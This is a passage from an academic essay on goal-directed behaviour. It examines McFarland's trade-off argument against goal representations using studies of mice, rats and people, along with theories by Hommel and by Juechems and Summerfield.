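At a switching cost of 10, no order of meals and drinks is better than the one followed by the bird with a margin of 3. Eating until full becomes the best plan only when the switching cost exceeds 30. After two meals, this bird is thirstier than it is hungry, but it eats two more. Its mechanism registers only the two deficits and the current activity, and needs no representation of a meal or of being full, even though an observer might say that the bird had set itself the goal of getting food. Persistence can therefore come from the switching cost without a goal in control, although some of people's commitment to their goals may be harder to explain this way.

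The results depend on the assumption that harm grows with the square of each deficit. If the harm at each step were the plain sum of the two deficits, the total would be 66 whatever the bird did first, and even a tiny penalty for switching would favour the single-minded bird. A biologist has to find out how harmful each deficit is before calling an animal's behaviour efficient.

### Efficient results and the mechanisms behind them

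In *The point of view of a zoologist*, McFarland bases his view that animals are efficient on the "principle of optimal design", which holds that a system that can change from one version to the next will tend to evolve towards the best configuration under the pressures acting on those versions. The pressure is natural selection for animals and the market for robots. He infers that all successful robots must have certain design features in common.

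These pressures act on results, but whether a representation guides an action is a question about the mechanism. Natural selection favours a bird that eats and drinks at the right times, however its brain manages it. McFarland and Bosser appear to accept this, since the publisher's synopsis of their book attributes to them the view that what matters in intelligent behaviour is the outcome rather than the mechanism.

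A bird that plans could represent the point (0, 0), consider all 462 orders of six meals and five drinks that would take it there, add up the costs of each and carry out the one with the lowest total. With a switching cost of 10, it might well choose four meals, five drinks and two more meals, as the bird with a margin of 3 does. Both birds would then be as efficient as possible, but only the planner represents where it is going. So even perfect efficiency wouldn't show that an animal lacks a goal.

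McFarland could correctly reply that the costs along the way decide between the 462 orders, since all of them end at the same point. But the end point determines which orders the bird considers. If the bird represented (2, 0) as the end point instead, it would be choosing among 126 orders of four meals and five drinks.

*Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (Spurrett, 2014) distinguishes two meanings of "common currency" that are easily confused. An "ultimate" currency describes a pattern in an animal's choices, such as a tendency to maximise calories or offspring. A "proximal" currency is a set of states inside the animal that represent values and help to select its actions. The bird with a margin of 3 behaves as if it were minimising squared deficits plus switching costs, although nothing inside it calculates squares.

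Spurrett's example from nature is the giant sea slug. It eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but it doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them. That restraint clearly helps it leave descendants. It happens because the slug releases a hormone during laying that inhibits the movement of its mouth, not because the slug assigns its eggs a low value. Spurrett also discusses the number of eggs that birds lay, which in many species is close to the number that would maximise a parent's lifetime reproductive success. Laying involves a trade-off between this year's young and next year's, but there is little reason to think anyone could change the number by rewarding or punishing a bird.

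One argument for a proximal currency starts from the body rather than from efficient behaviour. An animal can't walk to the field and the pond at once, so its competing tendencies must converge somewhere before they reach the muscles. Spurrett traces this "final common path" argument to the physiologist Sherrington and cites a 1975 paper by McFarland and Sibly as an example. Such a bottleneck makes it more likely that some unified value determines which tendency wins, but doesn't guarantee it, because one tendency can simply suppress another, as in the slug. The terms of a trade-off may not even be combined in one place. Forbes and Beer modelled an agent that had to balance feeding against avoiding predators, and treated its trade-offs as emerging from its nervous system, body and surroundings together.

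Real animals also fall short of perfect efficiency. *The Descent of Preferences* attributes this partly to the way brains encode quantities as differences from a shifting baseline, so adding some poor options can make two good ones seem more alike. Brains also save effort by grouping options. An animal may choose between foraging and resting before it compares any foods, and it may flee whenever the danger passes a threshold, without weighing flight against everything else. Spurrett thinks a patchwork of incomplete comparisons might be the best that an animal's time and brain allow.

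More thorough planning could become unmanageable. The planning bird had 462 orders to consider, but with four needs of five units each it would have nearly twelve billion. It may not have to be thorough to do well. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* compares a control system that was fully informed about its surroundings with one that attended selectively, in a complex, changing and hostile simulated environment. The comparison showed that an agent could ignore significant parts of its environment while pursuing more important goals and still be very successful.

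The value of an action can also be unclear. St Johnston, a roboticist who reviewed McFarland's 1993 book, asked how a robot could assess the consequences of behaviours that are useful only in combination. For example, no single random turn by a robot vacuum cleaner does much to clean the room, so it is hard to say what a turn is worth.

McFarland's best answer to these objections is probably that his argument needs only rough efficiency. If a bird takes account of four things out of ten every few seconds, an expected drink is still only one of the four. An inefficient animal needn't have goals either, since the slug's hormone works without any weighing of options or representation of an outcome. This seems a good answer to the complaint that animals are imperfect, but it doesn't help with the planning bird, which is perfectly efficient and still has a goal. Montefiore and Noble considered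 a similar possibility, that intentionality may not reside in observable behaviour or in "certain characteristic sets of equations".

### What hungry and thirsty mice do

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) put mice in much the same position as the imaginary bird. They kept the mice short of food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts at equal distances from their mouths, one for water and one for salted liquid food. When a certain smell signalled that both were available, the mouse got a small amount of whichever it licked first. The main behavioural results come from 15 mice over 22 sessions, each with hundreds of trials.

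The mice made the same choice many times in a row and then suddenly switched. A mouse behaving like the single-minded bird would have satisfied one need before turning to the other, and one behaving like the alternating bird would have reduced the larger deficit until the two were equal and then switched back and forth regularly. When hunger and thirst were about equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. The lengths of these runs fitted a process with a small, random chance of switching at each choice, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. Greater thirst made a mouse more likely to choose water, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did.

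These runs resemble the bouts of a bird that waits for a margin before switching. But the difficulty of switching does not directly explain them, because licking the other spout took no extra effort. The mice still chose in runs in another version of the experiment, where they moved freely and had to go back and forth across the chamber to collect the same reward repeatedly. Perhaps the tendency evolved in places where food and water are far apart, which makes switching harder, and persists where they are close together.

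Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in many parts of the brain. They looked at the second before each smell, when the mouse couldn't know when the next smell would come or whether it would signal a reward. The combined activity in that second predicted the mouse's next choice with high accuracy, and about 20 per cent of the neurons carried significant information about that choice. The prediction got worse just before a switch. If the activity had only been a trace of the last reward, the signal should have stayed clear.

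The researchers then used light to activate neurons that produce thirst. Hungry mice that had been choosing food sometimes switched to water. When they did, they tended to keep choosing water for at least 10 seconds after the light went off. In a separate test without spouts or smells, the same stimulation moved the brain activity towards the pattern that came before water choices, although sometimes nothing obvious changed. So thirst could shift this state without the mouse acting on it.

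In the researchers' model, hunger and thirst each deepen a well in a landscape, and the brain's state moves around that landscape with some random noise. The mouse's choice depends on where the state is when the mouse gets to choose. The state stays in a deep well for a while, until noise moves it out. Needs therefore affect behaviour indirectly, by changing the landscape.

This is fairly strong evidence against the second premise as an account of how mice choose from moment to moment. They weren't acting on the exact balance of their needs, and some intermediate state made them stick to a choice. Richman and colleagues call it a "goal state", but they use the term more loosely than "outcome representation". A persistent tendency to lick the left-hand spout would also predict the next choice, whether or not it represented water. In the model, the state moves only according to the local slope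 and the noise, like the marble if someone kept shaking its bowl. To find out whether the state represents a drink, experimenters would have to change what the mouse expected from the spout and see whether its choices changed accordingly.

### Choosing a goal and carrying it out

Even if an animal does weigh everything, the weighing might only settle what it does next. A bird might weigh a drink against a meal, choose the drink, and then let a representation of the pond guide it round the bushes. The represented outcome would be one term in the choice, in line with the third premise. During the walk, however, the bird would compare its position with that outcome, without weighing the outcome against hunger.

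Spurrett draws a related distinction between selecting an action and producing it from the many movements the body can perform. He doesn't think the two are fully independent. For example, an animal lying down generally can't choose to jump. But if selection can group options together and leave the details for later, as he suggests, something has to work out those details.

McFarland could answer that the bird keeps weighing its options after it starts walking. If the hawk returns, the bird will run for the hedge, even if it was steering accurately towards the pond. Spurrett makes a similar point about animals that switch between modes such as foraging and fleeing, since deciding when to leave a mode also depends on costs and benefits. Costs can affect the route too. A bird that takes a longer route under cover is trading distance against danger as it walks, so it isn't steering only to reduce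 its distance to the pond.

The detour still leads to the pond, so something must keep the bird heading there while it adjusts its path to avoid the hawk. This could be a representation of the pond or an attraction to glinting surfaces that the bird can see from under the hedge. The trade-off argument shows that detours and interruptions are compatible with the second explanation, but it doesn't rule out the first.

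### Influence and guidance

The fourth premise, that a term which others can outweigh does not guide the action, is the easiest to doubt. One problem is that a term that others can outweigh isn't always outweighed. A parliament may be able to dismiss the government at any time, but the government still governs until it does. If no hawk appears and the bird reaches the pond, it seems odd to say that its representation of the pond can't have guided it just because a hawk might have come.

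Another problem is that guidance need not mean sole control. A helmsman guides a ship even though the wind and current also affect where it goes. The summary of McFarland's definition in *Guilty Robots* uses the weaker phrase "informed by". If that is all he requires, a single term in a sum could qualify, because it informs the choice.

McFarland could reasonably reply that if contributing is enough, then thirst, the heat, the hawk and the stone in the bird's foot also guided its walk. Calling the walk "goal-directed" would then tell us only that an outcome representation was one of its causes. Anyone who wants the term to mean more has to explain what a goal does that the other causes do not, and there has been surprisingly little to draw on. In *GOALIATH*, Hommel (2021) observes that common sense and theories of action agree that goals drive human behaviour, but that there was no mechanistic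 theory of what goals are or how they affect the selection of actions.

In a storm, the wind can push much harder on the ship than the rudder does, but the wind doesn't change when the ship drifts off course. The helmsman guides the ship by turning the wheel according to where it is and where it is supposed to be going, and he could do this with a small share of the total force. The bird's case may be similar. An expected drink could add little to its tendency to set off and still determine which way it walks.

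## What would make a goal representation a distinctive cause

To tell whether an outcome representation guides a walk, we need to ask how it affects the walk, not how much. Suppose the thirsty bird can drink at a pond to the north or a stream to the east, and a state in its brain represents drinking at the pond. That state could affect the walk in at least four ways.

A goal representation could be a trigger that starts a learned routine, such as walking north past the oak, and then has no further effect. A version of this idea goes back to nineteenth-century psychologists such as William James. On their "ideomotor" theory, as Hommel describes it, we learn what each movement brings about and can later start the movement by activating the representation of its effect.

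The goal representation could add weight to the other motives for walking to the pond. Suppose thirst contributes 6 to either walk, the distance subtracts 2, and the expected drink adds 1 to the walk to the pond. The pond then scores 5 and the stream 4, so the bird goes to the pond. This is the role McFarland's argument allows an outcome representation to play.

A goal representation could be a reference value, like the setting on a thermostat, that brings a bird back on course if a gust blows it sideways.

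The goal representation could instead be a criterion by which the bird selects actions. A search term determines which pages count as matches, but it doesn't push any page forward. In the same way, the bird would use the representation to select whatever leads to drinking at the pond, which might be walking, flying over a fence, or waiting in the hedge until the hawk leaves.

### Changing the content and nothing else

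In a thought experiment, an experimenter rewrites the state so that it represents drinking at the stream, but leaves the bird's thirst, the weather, the hawk and both places the same. If the representation does nothing, the bird will still go to the pond. If it does something, the result depends on what role the representation plays.

| Role of the representation | Rewritten before the bird sets off | Rewritten halfway to the pond |
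|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bird starts its routine for the stream, if it has one | It carries on to the pond |
| Weight | It chooses the stream if the change tips the balance | It turns round only if the stream now scores higher, despite the longer walk |
| Reference value | It steers towards the stream | It turns towards the stream at once, but has no other method if a fence stops it |
| Criterion | It selects any actions that lead to the stream | It changes its route, its methods and what it looks out for |

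In the numerical example, rewriting the state moves the extra point from the pond to the stream, which now wins by 5 to 4. But if a hawk near the stream takes 3 points off that walk, rewriting the state changes the scores from 5 for the pond and 1 for the stream to 4 and 2, and the bird still goes to the pond. A weight can also only influence which walk the bird chooses, so something else has to get the bird to the water.

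Changing the bird's needs or surroundings would be less informative. More thirst would make both walks more attractive without favouring the stream. Moving the pond would redirect the bird, but it would also redirect a bird merely attracted to glinting surfaces. Experiments on rats come closer to changing the goal representation itself, because they usually change how attractive an outcome is. In artificial neural networks, researchers can alter internal states directly.

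A representation counts as a distinctive cause if changing only its content makes many different actions reorganise around the new outcome. When the bird's goal changes from the pond to a stream, for example, it turns east, flies over the fence, ignores the glint of the pond and listens for running water. No change in thirst would produce that pattern. The hawk might still send the bird to the hedge, so a representation can pass this test without outweighing every other influence. This is a good reason to reject McFarland's fourth premise, that a term does not guide the action if others can outweigh it.

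The two drinks in this test should be equally attractive, because if the bird preferred the stream's water, the change would affect value as well as content. A bird with a separate routine for each drinking place might also seem to reorganise its behaviour when the experimenter had only switched it from one routine to another. Putting an unfamiliar fence in its way would help to distinguish this from real reorganisation, because no routine would include a way round it. Systems can also pass the test to different degrees. Turning a thermostat's dial redirects the system, but only by changing when the heating switches on or off.

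### How actions compete in Hommel's theory

Hommel's theory, GOALIATH, treats goals mainly as criteria. In this theory, when someone first grasps a cup, their brain links the motor pattern for the movement with codes for what they then perceive, such as the grasp and the cup. Hommel calls this linked set an event file. It can also record that the movement was quick, easy or successful.

In Hommel's example, a right-handed person has learned to grasp a cup with the right hand, the left hand and the right foot. Later, the person wants to grasp a cup quickly, accurately and with little effort. Each of these features acts as a criterion and activates the event files that contain it. All three files match "grasp" and "cup", but the file for the right hand matches more of the other criteria, so it wins the competition and controls the movement. If the person only wants to grasp something, all three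 files match equally well and the choice is random.

The winning file also contains the effects the person expects, so their brain can compare these with what happens. The same codes can therefore help select an action and serve as a reference value for judging it.

Hommel cites several findings that make some such representation likely. When a movement will bring up a picture of a face or a house, the brain areas that process faces or houses become active before the person moves. People who press the wrong key often press the right one straight afterwards, which suggests that they compare the result with what they expected. Hommel concedes that the early brain activity might be a by-product, and that people could expect a result and check for it even when a stimulus alone drove the action. So neither finding shows that an outcome representation selected the action. Hommel introduces criteria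 separately, to explain why people behave differently in the same situation.

The criteria come from many sources. Hunger activates codes such as "edible" and "bring to mouth". Upbringing may make someone favour actions that display achievement or bring company. An experimenter's instructions can add arbitrary criteria, such as pressing the left key when a green light appears. A person who is both hungry and lonely might start with the criteria "hunger-reducing" and "socially interactive" and then invite friends to dinner.

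Much of this resembles McFarland's view that behaviour is a compromise between many influences. Hommel describes a goal as a "patchwork" of criteria that may conflict, so it makes little sense to say that one goal drives a person's behaviour. Competition between influences continues after an action starts. Someone reaching for one target is still affected by other possible targets long after their hand has begun to move.

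But McFarland and Hommel disagree about what competes. For McFarland, a represented outcome is one factor alongside hunger, risk and effort. In Hommel's theory, GOALIATH, hunger itself works by activating codes for results, such as having something edible in the mouth. Many of the competing factors are therefore outcome representations, even if "quickly" and "with little effort" are not. Hommel also holds that internal states guide goal-directed behaviour, and rejects the view that it merely emerges from the way an agent is built. If the theory is right, it supports McFarland's doubts that a single goal is in charge, but refutes his view that outcome representations don't guide actions.

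It would also pass the intervention test. If "spoon" replaced "cup" among the criteria, different event files would match, and the person might use a different hand, grip and route across the table. But event files record effects the agent has already experienced, so a bird that had never met a fence would need something more to find a way round it. Hommel also allows any sufficiently active code to act as a criterion, including one left over from an earlier task. In one experiment, people worked faster on an unrelated task after repeating rapid speech, but it would be odd to call speed their goal. Researchers dispute how well some findings of this kind replicate.

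GOALIATH is also a proposal rather than a test. Hommel assembled it from mechanisms that already had some evidence behind them, but did not build a working model of the whole theory. The theory shows how a goal could be a distinctive cause without being a single central controller.

### Distance to a desired state

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, give goals an even more basic role. They start from a problem with reinforcement learning, the theory that agents learn to choose whatever brings the most reward. Unlike a program that receives points in a video game, a bird that drinks receives only sensations, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Juechems and Summerfield propose that brains store desired levels of food, water and other things, and value an action by how far it moves the agent towards those levels.

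They plot the agent's present state and its desired state in a space with one dimension for each need. If hunger and thirst are the distances from the desired levels of food and water, then in the simplest case the overall distance is:

*distance = √(hunger² + thirst²)*

The value of an action is the reduction in that distance:

*value = distance before − distance after*

The bird that began with a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 5 was √61, or 7.81, from its desired state. A meal that lowered hunger to 5 would leave it 7.07 away, so the meal is worth 0.74. A drink that lowered thirst to 4 would leave it 7.21 away, so the drink is worth 0.60. If hunger and thirst were both 6, one meal and one drink would be worth more than two meals, because they reduce both deficits.

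The general formula replaces the squares with a power *k*, and takes the corresponding root:

*distance = (hunger^k + thirst^k)^(1/k)*

When *k* is 1, the meal and the drink each reduce the distance by 1, so the bird is indifferent between them. When *k* is very large, the distance depends almost entirely on the greatest need, so a drink barely reduces the distance while hunger is still 6.

If this distance is calculated with squares, it is the square root of the penalty in the earlier model of the hungry and thirsty bird. Unlike that model, the theory requires the brain to represent the desired state. If the brain does represent it, McFarland's third premise is backwards. A represented goal would give a meal or a drink its weight, rather than being weighed alongside them.

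Choices alone can't establish that, because the formula depends only on the difference between the desired and present levels. Raising the desired level of water by 3 has the same immediate effect as lowering the bird's present level by 3. Either way, its thirst becomes 8 and it now prefers a drink to a meal. But a bird with a higher target should drink until it reaches the new level, while a dehydrated bird should stop when it returns to the old one.

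The bird could not use a stored level of water to choose between the pond and the stream, since drinking at either would reduce its thirst, so a stored level falls short of the outcome representation in the example. Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to more specific goals. A high-school student decides to become a lawyer, then studies for her exams and turns down invitations because these choices bring her closer to law school. This is simpler than comparing every possible future, and the goal selects many different actions. But distance is much harder to define here than for thirst, which has a physical measure, because how far the student is from being a lawyer depends on how she thinks one becomes a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield recognise that the theory still has to explain how agents learn which states bring them closer to a goal.

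Juechems and Summerfield's evidence includes an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Participants earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants paid 2 units. They gave about equal weight to the numbers on offer and the imbalance in the zoo. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. The theory predicts this, but the payment rule made correcting the imbalance profitable, so someone who only wanted money would also have done it. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that converting both animals into money limits what the experiment can show.

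They also accept that reducing distance doesn't explain everything. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals consume saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Some behaviour seems to happen only because the animal likes the taste.

### Goals that combine

One way to show that goals do something weights can't is to look at an agent with two goals. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, goals control rational behaviour and are compositional. They control behaviour by making an agent take actions likely to achieve them, unlike desires, which may have no effect, and habits, which may not be rational. They are compositional because they combine with each other and with knowledge in systematic ways. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will still train, but will lengthen their runs gradually. If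 they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch.

The first property is close to a definition, and McFarland would deny that animals have anything of the kind. The second leads to a more interesting argument. Suppose a rat wants a big yellow cheese straight ahead and a small blue cheese to the left. Its best path curves left and then reaches the big cheese. If it wants the big cheese and a small pink cheese to the right, the best path curves right. Averaging these two paths sends the rat straight to the big cheese, and it misses both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals before planning, it can find a path to all three cheeses.

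If goals were weights on movements, an equal pull to the left and to the right would produce a useless average of the two. An animal that could reliably plan the path through all three cheeses on its first attempt would therefore be doing more than adding up tendencies to move. But it could still be weighing whole routes and giving the highest value to the one past all three cheeses. To value a route it had never tried, it would need to predict what it would find there, and that prediction would be an outcome representation. The example therefore counts against weights on movements, but not against weighing in general.

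There is a related result about rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent's goal takes the form of numbers attached to situations, which add up over time. The paper restates a 2021 theorem that some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the present situation. A bird that crosses two fields every morning can illustrate why. Suppose that its goal is to keep to the same side in both, and that its choice of side in the first field doesn't change anything about the second. Let *L₁* and *R₁* be the rewards for going left and right in the first field, and *L₂* and *R₂* the rewards in the second. Both of the acceptable totals, *L₁ + L₂* and *R₁ + R₂*, have to be higher than both of the unacceptable ones, *L₁ + R₂* and *R₁ + L₂*. But adding up each pair gives the same sum:

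*(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂)*

No choice of numbers can make both acceptable totals higher than the unacceptable ones, because the goal concerns how one action relates to another, and separate rewards for each action do not capture that relationship.

This is a modest problem for an animal that weighs only its present circumstances. If the bird remembered which side it took in the first field, the reward in the second could depend on that memory, and the problem would disappear. It follows only that momentary weights aren't enough for some goals.

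The paper also distinguishes how an agent represents a goal from what the goal means, which is roughly how the goal ranks possible courses of action. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" may rank them in much the same way, but the second makes planning easier because thinking of a dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Changing a representation may therefore affect only how well an agent plans and not what it aims for, so the intervention test has to change which result the representation stands for.

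### People who stick to what they chose

In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) review evidence that choosing a goal makes people keep it even when a better option appears. This shouldn't happen if people merely weighed their options at every moment. They define goals as mental representations of desired future outcomes that guide sustained behaviour. They call a goal stable when a person who has selected it becomes more likely to take an action just because the action fits that goal.

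People often persist because they have already spent time or money (the sunk-cost effect). Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, tried to rule this out by asking people to reconsider before they had put in any work. In their first experiment, 56 adults read four stories, each about two sets of characters in need of help, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens. Helping one set required an easy task, and helping the other required a harder version of it, such as clicking 20 times instead of 5. One group saw the tasks before choosing whom to help. The other group chose first, then learned that their choice required the harder task and could switch. Participants who saw the tasks first picked the harder task in an average of 1.14 of the 4 stories, compared with 2.89 for those who chose first.

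Chu and Schulz found much the same in 42 children aged four to six, who had to copy easy or hard drawings. The averages were 1.14 and 2.81. Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal is valuable as soon as we adopt it because it guides what we think about and do next.

Ordinary preferences could account for much of the difference. In the group that chose first, the harder task always involved the characters a participant had picked. In the other group, presumably only about half of the harder tasks involved the characters a participant would have picked. If people accept a harder task only for characters they prefer, and the second group did so in an average of 1.14 out of 4 stories, then preference outweighed effort in about twice as many, or 2.28. People who chose first should therefore have stuck with the harder task about 2.28 times without any commitment. The remaining difference is roughly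 0.6 of a story for adults and 0.5 for children. With fewer than 30 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

A second experiment with 41 adults is harder to explain by preference. On some trials, participants learned that the characters they had chosen to help had already received help. They stuck with the harder task on an average of 0.85 of 2 such trials, compared with 1.41 of 2 when help was still needed. The drop shows that people care whether the goal still serves a purpose. The remaining persistence may reflect commitment, or some participants may not have thought much about a short online task.

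Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, used navigation games in which players moved a figure to one of two equally desirable restaurants in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention commitment, and commitment could make players slower. When an unexpected drift made the original restaurant the worse choice, people still tended to continue towards it. They also preferred paths that committed them to one restaurant over paths that kept both within reach. In another game, they committed to a distant destination before reaching the nearer one. An agent that only maximised its expected reward would do none of these things.

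### Commitment and the cost of switching

An animal can persist without having a goal, like the imaginary bird that switched only when another option was better by some margin. Perhaps people also persist only because switching takes time or effort.

*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on this. Thirty people played a game in which they filled fishing nets with crab, octopus or fish and earned 25 pence for each full net. The amounts on offer changed from trial to trial, sometimes sharply. A net could hold only one kind of animal, so switching emptied it. Suppose a net that holds 40 already contains 20 octopuses, and the offers are 2 octopuses or 10 crabs. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with octopus takes 10 more trials and starting again with crab takes 4, so the player should switch,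 even though it means losing the 20 octopuses.

The researchers compared people's choices with those of a model that simulated how the offers might develop and chose whichever animal would fill the net soonest. The model accounted for the contents lost by switching, but people persisted longer than it did, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled. The animals appeared in a random order on every trial, so players, unlike the hungry and thirsty mice, couldn't persist by repeating the same movement.

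There could still be a mental cost of switching that the model left out. On the simplest account, people switch when:

*value of the best alternative − value of the current goal > cost of switching*

A single cost of switching doesn't explain the players' choices. Even if that cost increased as the net filled, a drop of 3 in the current goal's value would have the same effect as a rise of 3 in the alternative's. Instead, as players got closer to filling a net, they became less sensitive to both values, but lost more of their sensitivity to the alternatives. They noticed when their own catch got worse and increasingly overlooked better ones.

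Selective attention might make a goal representation a distinctive cause. In a separate session, the three animals flashed up for half a second before each choice, and players had to click where each had been. Players were faster and more accurate for the animal they were currently collecting, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had been collecting it. They knew that their answers had no effect on the offers. Players with a stronger bias also tended to persist longer, with a correlation of 0.50.

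So the choice of crab or octopus affected both what people caught and what they remembered in a task unrelated to catching it. This resembles the reorganisation that the intervention test is meant to detect. But the players selected their own targets, usually because the offer was good, so the animal they were pursuing may have drawn their attention because they had come to associate it with reward. Holton and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although attention moved quickly to a new target, which fits better with an effect of the current goal than with a long history of rewards.

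They also gave the task to 23 people with brain damage. Four had damage to a particular part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, where activity in healthy players had tracked progress towards a full net. These four showed less excessive persistence than the other patients and healthy people of the same age. In a separate analysis, five patients with damage in the same area, including these four, needed about 0.76 fewer trials per net than the other patients. They could still pursue a goal and abandon it at sensible times, so this kind of commitment doesn't seem necessary for pursuing goals in general. But five patients is a very small sample, and *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, also links the region to comparing the values of different options. The damage may have affected how these patients valued the animals as well as how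 firmly they stuck to one.

Holton and colleagues give three reasons for stable goals, which are only partly about switching. A settled goal saves the effort of considering every alternative, protects a decision from passing temptations, and can provide motivation of its own. Someone may join a game of football to see friends and get some exercise, but during the game they try to score, and working out how each pass would affect their friendships would hardly help. McFarland's agent would keep consulting the original values, whereas this player weighs them when deciding to play, and the goal of scoring then controls much of what they do from moment to moment. People may still monitor whether things are going well enough to continue with a goal, without comparing it with everything else they could be doing.

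The most telling pattern is that people can stick to a goal while changing how they pursue it. If the usual shop has run out of lasagne sheets, a cook may drive across town for some rather than make a curry. A general reluctance to switch would discourage trying a new shop as well as a new recipe. If the reluctance applied only to changing the dish, something in the cook would have to track which actions belong to making lasagne, whichever shop they involve, and that would be an outcome representation acting as a criterion. Holton and colleagues cite a study with roughly this pattern, in which people tended to choose goals by what had paid off before but planned flexibly how to reach them.

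An experiment closer to the intervention test would assign the goals at random. Some players would have to fill the net with crab and others with octopus, and both groups would get the same offers and rewards. The experimenters would then disable the usual way of catching either animal. If the players' memory, attention and search for a new method all favoured the assigned animal, neither an earlier preference nor a reluctance to change would be enough to explain the result.

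## What devaluation experiments on rats show

An experimenter can't tell a rat to seek a different food, but can make the food it has been working for unappealing and see whether it keeps working. Anthony Dickinson, a psychologist at Cambridge, made this the main way of studying goals in animals. He wanted to know whether rats press a lever because they represent the food, or only because pressing has been rewarded before.

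The second possibility is that the rat presses the lever out of habit. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* explains habits using Thorndike's law of effect, according to which a reward strengthens the connection between an action and the stimuli present at the time. If pressing has often led to food, the sight of the lever becomes enough to make the rat press. This connection includes no representation of the food that strengthened it.

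In *Planning, Memory, and Decision Making*, Seed, Clayton and colleagues set out Dickinson's two criteria for goal-directed action. An action meets the goal criterion if it changes as soon as the value of its outcome changes, even if the animal has never experienced the action leading to the outcome at its new value. It meets the instrumental criterion if it is sensitive to the causal link between action and outcome, so the animal changes what it does or stops when the link breaks. Together, the criteria resemble Bennett's initial conjecture about wanting and thinking.

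Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that we shouldn't explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires without experimental evidence of both. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they defend this requirement by pointing out how readily people explain things this way, even a sunflower turning to the light. They think no realist account of beliefs and desires will be credible until someone specifies when such explanations are unacceptable.

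### Spoiling the food

In a typical devaluation experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever, feeds the rat pellets and injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Control rats get the same food and injections, but far enough apart that the rats don't connect the two. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts presses. Garrett (2023) explains that offering pellets with no lever present shows whether the rats have stopped wanting them.

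During the test, pressing produces nothing. If it still produced pellets, a rat that had never represented them could learn from the test itself that pressing now led to something nasty. Suppose that a rat stores only a number for how well pressing has worked, and that each press moves the number a tenth of the way towards the value of what it produces. The number starts at 1, a good pellet is worth 1 and a spoiled pellet is worth −1. After ten presses that produce pellets, the number is still 1 for a control rat, but for a rat that dislikes pellets it is:

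*−1 + 2 × 0.9¹⁰ = −0.30*

The second rat would soon press less, although it had no representation of pellets when it started. If pressing produces nothing, the number falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, in both rats, so they should press equally often. So if the rat that got ill presses less, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing leads to pellets and that pellets are bad.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a stricter control. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another without having to do anything. In the first experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods strictly alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food.

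In both experiments, when the lever produced nothing, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the other food. All the rats had learned to press and had come to dislike something they used to eat in the same chamber. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference in pressing must therefore depend on which food the pressing had produced, and a simple connection between lever and press does not include that information.

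The lever itself might still have put the rats off, because it was always there when they earned the pellets, just as a restaurant can put off someone who once got food poisoning there. Dickinson's group dealt with this by training rats to push a single pole, one way for one food and the other way for another. When the rats had eaten their fill of one food, they pushed the pole less in the direction that had earned it. The pole looked the same whichever way they pushed, so the rats must have connected each movement with its own food.

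Researchers now commonly devalue a food by letting a rat fill up on it. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* gives the example of a rat that earns pellets by pressing a lever and sugar solution by pulling a chain. The rat then has free access to one of these until it wants no more. If it has filled up on pellets, it will tend to pull the chain.

An outcome's value can also rise. In one series of experiments, thirsty rats learned several responses that earned drinks with slightly different flavours. The experimenters then paired one flavour with illness or, in another experiment, with sugar. When the responses no longer produced anything, the rats made fewer of those that had earned the flavour paired with illness and more of those that had earned the flavour paired with sugar. This is good evidence that the rats had stored in some detail what each response produced,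 since the flavours hardly mattered to them during training. The results also make it hard to attribute the earlier findings to nausea interfering with whatever a rat was doing.

### Free food and broken links

Experimenters test the instrumental criterion by weakening the link between the action and the food without making the food any less attractive. One measure of the link is:

*contingency = chance of food after a press − chance of food without a press*

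Suppose that in any second a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05, and that pellets never arrive otherwise. The contingency, which is the difference pressing makes to the probability of a pellet, is 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets with probability 0.05 in each second when the rat doesn't press, a press is followed by a pellet as often as before, but the contingency is zero because the rat would get just as many pellets by sitting still. In experiments of this kind, including those of Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, rats press less once the extra pellets are added.

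A simple law of effect does not obviously predict that rats will press less when food also comes free, since food still follows some of their presses and should go on strengthening the connection. But the drop could have more mundane explanations. Free pellets fill the rat up, and they also reward whatever else it is doing, such as sniffing the food tray, which takes time away from the lever. Experimenters can test the second explanation by giving the rat two actions that earn different foods. If only one of these foods also comes free, time spent sniffing should reduce both actions, but rats mainly cut back on the one that earns the free food. They could still be tiring of that particular food, so the experimenter has to keep the amounts small.

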